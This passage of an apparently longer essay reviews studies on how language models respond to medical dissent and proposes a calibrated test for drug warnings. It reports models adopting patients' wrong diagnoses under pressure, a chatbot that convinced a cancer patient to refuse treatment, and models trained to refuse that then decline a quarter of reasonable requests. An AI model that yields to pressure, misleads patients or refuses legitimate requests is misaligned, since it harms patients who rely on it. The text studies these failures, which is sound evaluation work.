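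> No. Danish researchers followed 657,461 children and found slightly fewer autism diagnoses among those who had the MMR vaccine. The result is consistent with an increase of about 2% at most, and children with an autistic brother or sister showed no increase either. The chance that MMR causes autism is well under 1%. The CDC changed its page in November 2025 because the health secretary ordered it, not because of a new MMR study. I would reconsider if a study of similar size found more autism in vaccinated children and a separate team confirmed it. Fever and rash are common side effects, and about 1 child in 3,000 to 4,000 has a seizure brought on by fever, which is frightening but rarely does lasting harm. The safest choice for most children is to have the vaccine on time. If your child has a weakened immune system or has had a severe allergic reaction, it's best to talk to the doctor first.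 If your child is losing words or skills, I'd ask for a developmental assessment now. You can report a suspected reaction to the US vaccine safety system without proof that the vaccine caused it.

Someone taking the hypothetical new drug asks whether it destroys the liver, soon after the trial of 6,000 people has ended.

> It probably can cause liver failure, but rarely. Doctors have reported a cluster of cases, and insurance records from another country show more liver failure with this drug than with an older one. None of the 6,000 people who took it in a recent trial had liver failure, so the rate is unlikely to be above 1 in 2,000. The chance that the drug is to blame is about 75%, though a cautious reading of the same evidence would put it nearer 40%. Records from a second country, or the regulator's own review, could change that figure a lot. I'd advise against stopping the drug on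 your own before you know what stopping would do. I suggest calling your prescriber this week to ask about a liver blood test and whether another drug would suit you. You need medical help the same day if your skin or eyes turn yellow, your urine turns dark or you become confused. If any of this has already happened, I'd also report it to the regulator, with the dates you started the drug and the symptoms began. What are you taking it for?

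The last person says that companies and governments hide all the safety data, so no answer can be trusted. The model has to acknowledge what is true in this, because the person may know about real cases of hidden data. It can also point to data the companies do not control. Gavin and colleagues describe how the FDA's Sentinel system and its European counterpart, DARWIN EU, send the same query to many organisations that hold patient records, and each organisation runs it on its own data.

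> Companies have hidden some safety data. For example, the main paper on the painkiller rofecoxib left out three heart attacks. But they almost certainly haven't hidden all of it, because hospitals, insurers and national health services keep their own records, and regulators in the United States and Europe search many of them for side effects. Anyone can also search the public databases of reported reactions. It is still quite possible that something is missing for a particular drug. Which drug are you worried about? The next things to check are whether all its registered trials have published results and whether regulators in several countries agree about its risks. A finished trial with no results, or an internal document that contradicts a published paper, would be a good reason for suspicion. Until then, a claim about drugs in general isn't a good reason to stop a prescribed medicine.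 A pharmacist can go through the known risks with you. If you think a medicine has harmed you, you can report it to the regulator without going through the company or your doctor.

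## How language models treat medical dissent

Most experiments on chatbots and health claims measure false alarms by giving a model false claims and counting how often it agrees. Few include true claims that sound doubtful, so much less is known about missed warnings. The results also go out of date quickly, because companies often replace a model before a journal publishes the test of it.

### When the patient insists

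One of the most recent tests is *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026). Nine models read 1,391 descriptions of an illness and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a different diagnosis in three messages, without adding any new symptoms. By the end, the models ranked the patient's wrong diagnosis first in 23.2% of all conversations, and in 32.1% of those where it was close to the right one.

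Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT at the time, were the least likely to adopt a patient's wrong diagnosis. When the patient suggested a diagnosis that was close but wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient named a disease that does not exist, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it, GPT-5.6 Luna did so 2.8% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B, an older Google model, did so half the time.

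When the patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. Some of the cases were very hard, and reconsidering an uncertain diagnosis can be sensible, but every model became less accurate under pressure on the easier cases, which came from US medical licensing questions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy when the patient pushed a close but wrong diagnosis. Repeating a belief adds almost no evidence for it, so the models should hardly have changed their diagnoses.

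The most persuasive simulated patient claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors. Models adopted this patient's wrong diagnosis 43% of the time. Many people with a real, unrecognised side effect could truthfully say that doctors had dismissed them too, so a history of dismissal does little to distinguish true claims from false ones.

Manoranjan and colleagues also describe a real case. In 2025 a chatbot convinced Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors whose study the chatbot had cited and misdescribed, and both contradicted the chatbot. Riley still refused treatment until it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

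A user's claimed profession also affects the answer. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models. After a model had answered a medical question correctly, a user challenged it with a false claim. The models gave in 5.1% of the time to a layperson and 9.0% of the time to someone claiming to be a physician.

Citing several fake sources raised the rate at which models agreed with a false claim from 2.0% to 3.1% when the claim came with the original question, but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% when the claim came after the model had answered. The models' written reasoning contained more checking of the sources in the second case, which may explain the difference.

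Ping and colleagues also found that the rate of giving in varied more between questions than between models. Percentages from different studies therefore can't be used to rank models or show that they are improving unless the studies used the same questions.

*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, by Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), comes closer to measuring how models treat medical dissent. It tested 14 models between March and September 2025, and newer versions have since replaced the main commercial ones. In scripted conversations, users praised or doubted 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 alternative ones. Responses were unsafe in 14.4% of conversations when the user's view contradicted the evidence and in 5.1% when it agreed with it.

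Most of that gap came from alternative treatments. Responses were unsafe 15.4% of the time when users promoted one and 1.6% when users doubted it. For standard treatments, the figures were 13.4% when users doubted them and 8.7% when users supported them, a difference that could be due to chance (*P* = 0.06). The study therefore shows that models were more likely to respond unsafely to users who promoted alternative treatments, but only suggests the same for users who doubted standard ones.

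The script also ended with a request for promotional text for a blog. That request was involved in 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure, so someone who only asks a question probably runs a smaller risk than 14.4%.

Longer conversations were safer in the cancer study but riskier in Ping and colleagues' trials, probably because their scripts differed. In the cancer study, users thanked the model for advice it might never have given, and a model that could see the earlier messages could correct them. In Ping's trials, the second message directly attacked the model's answer.

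### False studies and false authority

People also bring chatbots studies that may be wrong or invented. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, built a test of how models handle such studies, called MedCounterFact. They replaced the treatment in reports of real randomised trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The resulting 809 questions each asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with the substituted treatment. Nine models answered them, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

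The models mostly accepted the altered trials, even when the treatment was heroin or mustard gas. They expressed more doubt when they saw the question without the trials. Telling them to be sceptical helped only a little. Even then, no model answered "uncertain" as much as 13 percentage points more often for the altered trials than for the real ones. In one response, the model suggested that a SIM card in a trial report might be a flat, absorbable material. But in another, the model objected that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article.

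The models could reasonably accept trials of drugs with made-up names, because the name of a real new drug would look just as unfamiliar. A model that rejected every surprising trial would also have rejected the VIGOR results on rofecoxib. Some answers may also have just summarized the studies accurately, since the questions asked what the studies found. But a useful reply would have pointed out that a trial of mustard gas as a treatment can't be genuine, and the models rarely did so.

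A study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, published in February 2026, tested language models on false medical claims from three sources. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes these as hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and short cases written by doctors. The invented advice in one note was to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Mount Sinai's account mentions nine models, but Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports 20.

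According to Reuters, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, almost 47% of those in hospital notes and 9% of those from Reddit. The researchers concluded that a claim's style mattered more than its accuracy, but that conclusion is too strong because the sources contained different claims. One of the social media myths recommended putting garlic in the rectum, which is easier to reject than advice to drink cold milk for a sore oesophagus.

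The effect of authority is a fairer comparison, because the researchers changed only the wording around the claim. Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog, reports that acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when a senior doctor was said to endorse the claim. Saying that the claim was popular made models much less likely to accept it. GPT-4o, one of the stronger performers, accepted 10.6% of the false claims, and the small model Gemma-3-4B accepted up to 64%, though both models are now old.

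If informal wording makes models more sceptical, they could also miss real harms, such as the menstrual changes that people described on social media after COVID-19 vaccination. The Mount Sinai study can't show how models would treat such posts, because every medical claim it tested was false.

### Vaccines and other everyday questions

For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 ordinary medical questions in late 2024. Depending on the chatbot, doctors judged 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers problematic and 5% to 13% unsafe.

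A *BMJ Open* study of five chatbots from February 2025 found a higher rate. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 20% were highly problematic. But the researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, so the rate for ordinary questions may be lower. The answers contained few caveats, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list of references. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer.

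The largest of these vaccine tests is VaxEval, a set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish and Chinese. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 13 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which their makers have since replaced. The models' average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. A Polish study, *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, found an average accuracy of 93% for four chatbots.

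In VaxEval, models answered 93.0% of questions about myths correctly, but only 85.0% of those about safety and side effects. The safety questions may have been harder. Still, a model can be good at rejecting myths and miss real dangers. In one error that Chen and colleagues examined, a model failed to identify pregnancy as a reason not to give a live vaccine.

VaxEval also takes its correct answers from official guidance and published research. This works well for established facts, but the test can't reward a model for noticing a new harm before the authorities do.

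The Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics at the University of Pennsylvania ran a small, informal test of ChatGPT in October 2026, during a measles outbreak. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended the vaccine and said the best evidence shows no link between the vaccine and autism. When asked what to tell a doctor to support refusing the vaccine, it suggested bringing the child's medical history. It also offered to go through the evidence behind particular worries.

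ChatGPT gave a poor answer when the testers asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks. It promised to separate papers on real adverse effects from those later contradicted or retracted, but listed none. Ross counts this among the ways ChatGPT resisted attempts to make it support refusal, but a parent could reasonably want those papers. The vaccine occasionally causes seizures from fever, and leaving out the research on them could make a suspicious parent think the chatbot is hiding something. Like the 37 questions put to America.gov, this test is too small to show how often such failures happen.

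### Rejecting sound claims

Chatbots seem to rarely refuse ordinary questions outright. In the *BMJ Open* study, they refused only two of 250, and both refusals came from Meta AI. But a model can also dismiss a true claim in a confident, complete answer, and a count of refusals doesn't include such answers.

Training a model to resist false claims can make it reject sound ones too. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models for text that treated a brand-name drug and its generic version as different drugs. A model might be asked to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Three GPT models complied every time, although earlier work had shown that they could match brand names to generic names.

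The researchers then trained two small models on 300 examples of refusing such requests. On new requests about cancer drugs, the models refused 100% and 99% of the time. But they complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 reasonable requests, and their stated reason for each refusal was that the request might be unrealistic. Chen and colleagues call this a successful balance. Twenty requests give only a rough estimate, but refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests is a serious drawback, particularly since a true warning about a new drug may also sound unrealistic at first.

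The Mount Sinai study also tested whether models could detect logical fallacies in prompts. According to Science-Based Medicine, they wrongly found one in up to 62% of the plainly worded prompts. A chatbot that makes this mistake could accuse someone of bad reasoning when they have only asked a question, which is a different error from rejecting a true medical claim.

*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests models on matching cancer treatments to patients' tumours, treats needless rejection as a calibration error. When a treatment has only partial support, a model can err by calling it unsupported or by calling it supported without the necessary caveats. New drug warnings usually have partial support too. The paper also cites CARES, a healthcare test in which models complied with some harmful requests and refused some safe ones.

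A model may also reject a sound claim because official advice has changed since its training. Draelos and colleagues point out that old advice is more common online than new advice, and that models can favour whatever is most common. They describe this as a risk but did not measure it. Researchers could measure it by asking a model the same questions before and after a regulator changes a label or a journal retracts a paper, with and without a search tool. They should include changes that discredit a claim as well as changes that support one, since a model that is slow to reflect a retraction will keep repeating a false claim.

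### Why a test needs true warnings

If every claim in a test is false, a model that rejects everything gets a perfect score. Something similar happened in the Mount Sinai study. One model appeared to accept very few false claims because it had declined to answer in the required form, according to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary of the paper.

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a one-sided test can hide. The test contains 5,001 invented prescriptions, each with a patient's details, and a little under half are safe. About half of the safe ones look risky, which makes it harder to score well by flagging anything unusual. The next table gives results for two guard models, which screen text for harmful content, and for a general model that the researchers trained to check each type of risk against the patient's details.

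| Model | Dangerous prescriptions missed | Safe prescriptions flagged | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2.6% | 80.3% | 60.1% |
| The original Llama Guard | 99.7% | 0.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 4.0% | 7.2% | 94.5% |

The models' ranking depends on the mix of prescriptions in the test. Llama Guard 2 did better than the trained model on the dangerous prescriptions, and the original Llama Guard did best on the safe ones, although it missed nearly all the dangerous ones.

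A test of how models treat medical dissent needs both true and false claims, but that alone is not enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Medical Misinformation in Hemangioma Patient Education*, asked ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to sort 82 texts about haemangiomas, growths made of blood vessels, into rumours and accurate information. Some of the texts came from international guidelines and medical education websites, so a model might do well by recognising official language. To measure missed warnings, a test needs true claims that contradicted the official position when people first made them.

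### How to test calibration

Such a test would start with pairs of warnings, one that proved true and one that proved false, matched as closely as possible on the type of product, the kind of evidence and the qualifications of the person who raised them. If the true warnings all came from journals and the false ones from social media, a model could tell them apart by style. Thalidomide and Bendectin make a good pair, because women took both drugs in pregnancy and William McBride accused both of causing birth defects.

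For each warning, researchers would assemble a packet of the evidence available on a certain date. The packet for rofecoxib in August 2001 would include the VIGOR paper, the FDA's reviews, the critics' analysis, Merck's reply and the research on naproxen. Someone who doesn't know how the case ended should choose the documents by a fixed rule, because the selection could otherwise reveal the outcome.

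The model would then state a probability for a claim precise enough to score, such as "Bendectin raises the rate of major birth defects by at least half," which the evidence shows is false. "Bendectin is unsafe" is too vague, because it could cover the very small increase in birth defects that recent studies have not ruled out.

The Brier score measures how close such probabilities come to what turned out to be true. For each claim, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the claim was true or 0 if it was false, and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* claims:

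Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose the thalidomide packet ends in December 1961 and the Bendectin packet in 1982. A model that assigns 90% to thalidomide and 20% to Bendectin scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on the first and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 on the second. Its Brier score is the average of the two, 0.025.

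| Stated probabilities | Thalidomide (true) | Bendectin (false) | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| 50% for both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5% for both | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.4525 |
| 95% for both | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.4525 |

Always dismissing warnings and always believing them are equally bad here, and both score worse than answering 50% every time.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a claim has probability *q* of being true given the evidence, and the model says *p*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For a claim with a 30% chance of being true, saying 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 10% to sound reassuring gives 0.25.

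The Brier score can still hide missed warnings when few claims are true. If 5 of 100 warnings are true and a model assigns all of them a probability of 0%, its score is 0.05, which looks excellent even though the model missed every true warning. Researchers should therefore report the rates of missed warnings and false alarms separately. Both rates depend on the probability threshold, so it makes sense to use the thresholds for action, such as 5% for mentioning a suspicion and 20% for suggesting a blood test.

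A test in which half the warnings are true creates another difficulty, because most warnings people bring to a chatbot are probably false. Suppose a model starts from the assumption that 10% of warnings are true and is given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. It should give the warning a 25% chance of being true. In the test, the same evidence justifies 75%, so a sensible estimate would look far too low. Researchers can avoid this by telling the model what share of the test's warnings are true.

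The model should also write a reply to a patient, because it could state a 30% risk and then tell the patient that the drug is safe. Checking whether the reply fits the stated probability takes careful grading. In Kouzy and colleagues' study, the grading model's labels matched the final human classification only 72.7% of the time. Finally, researchers should repeat each case with a patient who pushes back without new evidence, to see whether the probability changes.

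Two studies already include parts of this test. Khosravi and colleagues report misses and false alarms separately. Manoranjan and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and included patients who proposed the correct diagnosis. The models rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5, so the ratings are too coarse to show whether they distinguish a 30% risk from a 60% one. Neither these studies nor the other experiments on false claims combine dated evidence on real drug warnings with probabilities scored against the outcome.

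### Models that already know the outcome

The main obstacle to testing current models on old cases is that they were trained on text that reveals how those cases ended. If a model given only evidence from 2001 puts the chance that rofecoxib causes heart attacks at 95%, its estimate may reflect training data about Merck's withdrawal of the drug in 2004. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't remove that information. Its score would be far better than it could achieve on a new drug.

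One remedy is for researchers to disguise the cases by changing the names, dates and places, and altering the numbers slightly without changing what they imply. MedCounterFact gives some reason to think this could work, since models given a made-up treatment name mostly followed the trial results provided. But some cases are hard to disguise. A sedative that causes babies to be born with missing limbs is obviously thalidomide, and leaving out the limb defects would remove the main evidence.

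Researchers can check whether a case is well disguised by asking the model to name the drug, then drop any case it recognises. They can also reverse the results in a second version of the packet, so that the harm appears in the comparison group. If the model gives the same probability for both versions, it is probably relying on memory. Less famous cases would also help. The European drug safety committee's 514 decisions on signals from 2016 to 2025 offer many more cases than the well-known scandals.

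Another remedy is to use models trained only on text written before the outcome was known. A model trained on text from before 2000 could not have learned about the rofecoxib withdrawal, unless wrongly dated or updated web pages added later material. It would also have less text to learn from. More importantly, its score would not show how well the model that patients use performs. For recent warnings, researchers can instead use an ordinary model whose training ended before the outcome, with its search tool switched off or limited to earlier pages.

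The cleanest remedy is to use unresolved signals, such as the 21 that the European committee still had open at the end of 2025. Researchers could publish a model's probability for each signal before the committee decides, then score the probabilities afterward. They could ask pharmacists and doctors for probabilities at the same time as the model, to see whether it does better than the people patients might otherwise consult.

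A single year brings few results. If a model missed 5 of the 26 signals that led to a change in 2025, its rate of missed warnings would be 19%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 38%. Adding signals from other years or from the FDA would narrow the interval. The score would also partly measure how well the model predicts regulators, who can be wrong. Independent reviewers could judge the same signals some years later, without knowing what the committee had decided. By then companies would have replaced the model, but researchers could still use the scored signals to test other models whose training ended before the decisions.
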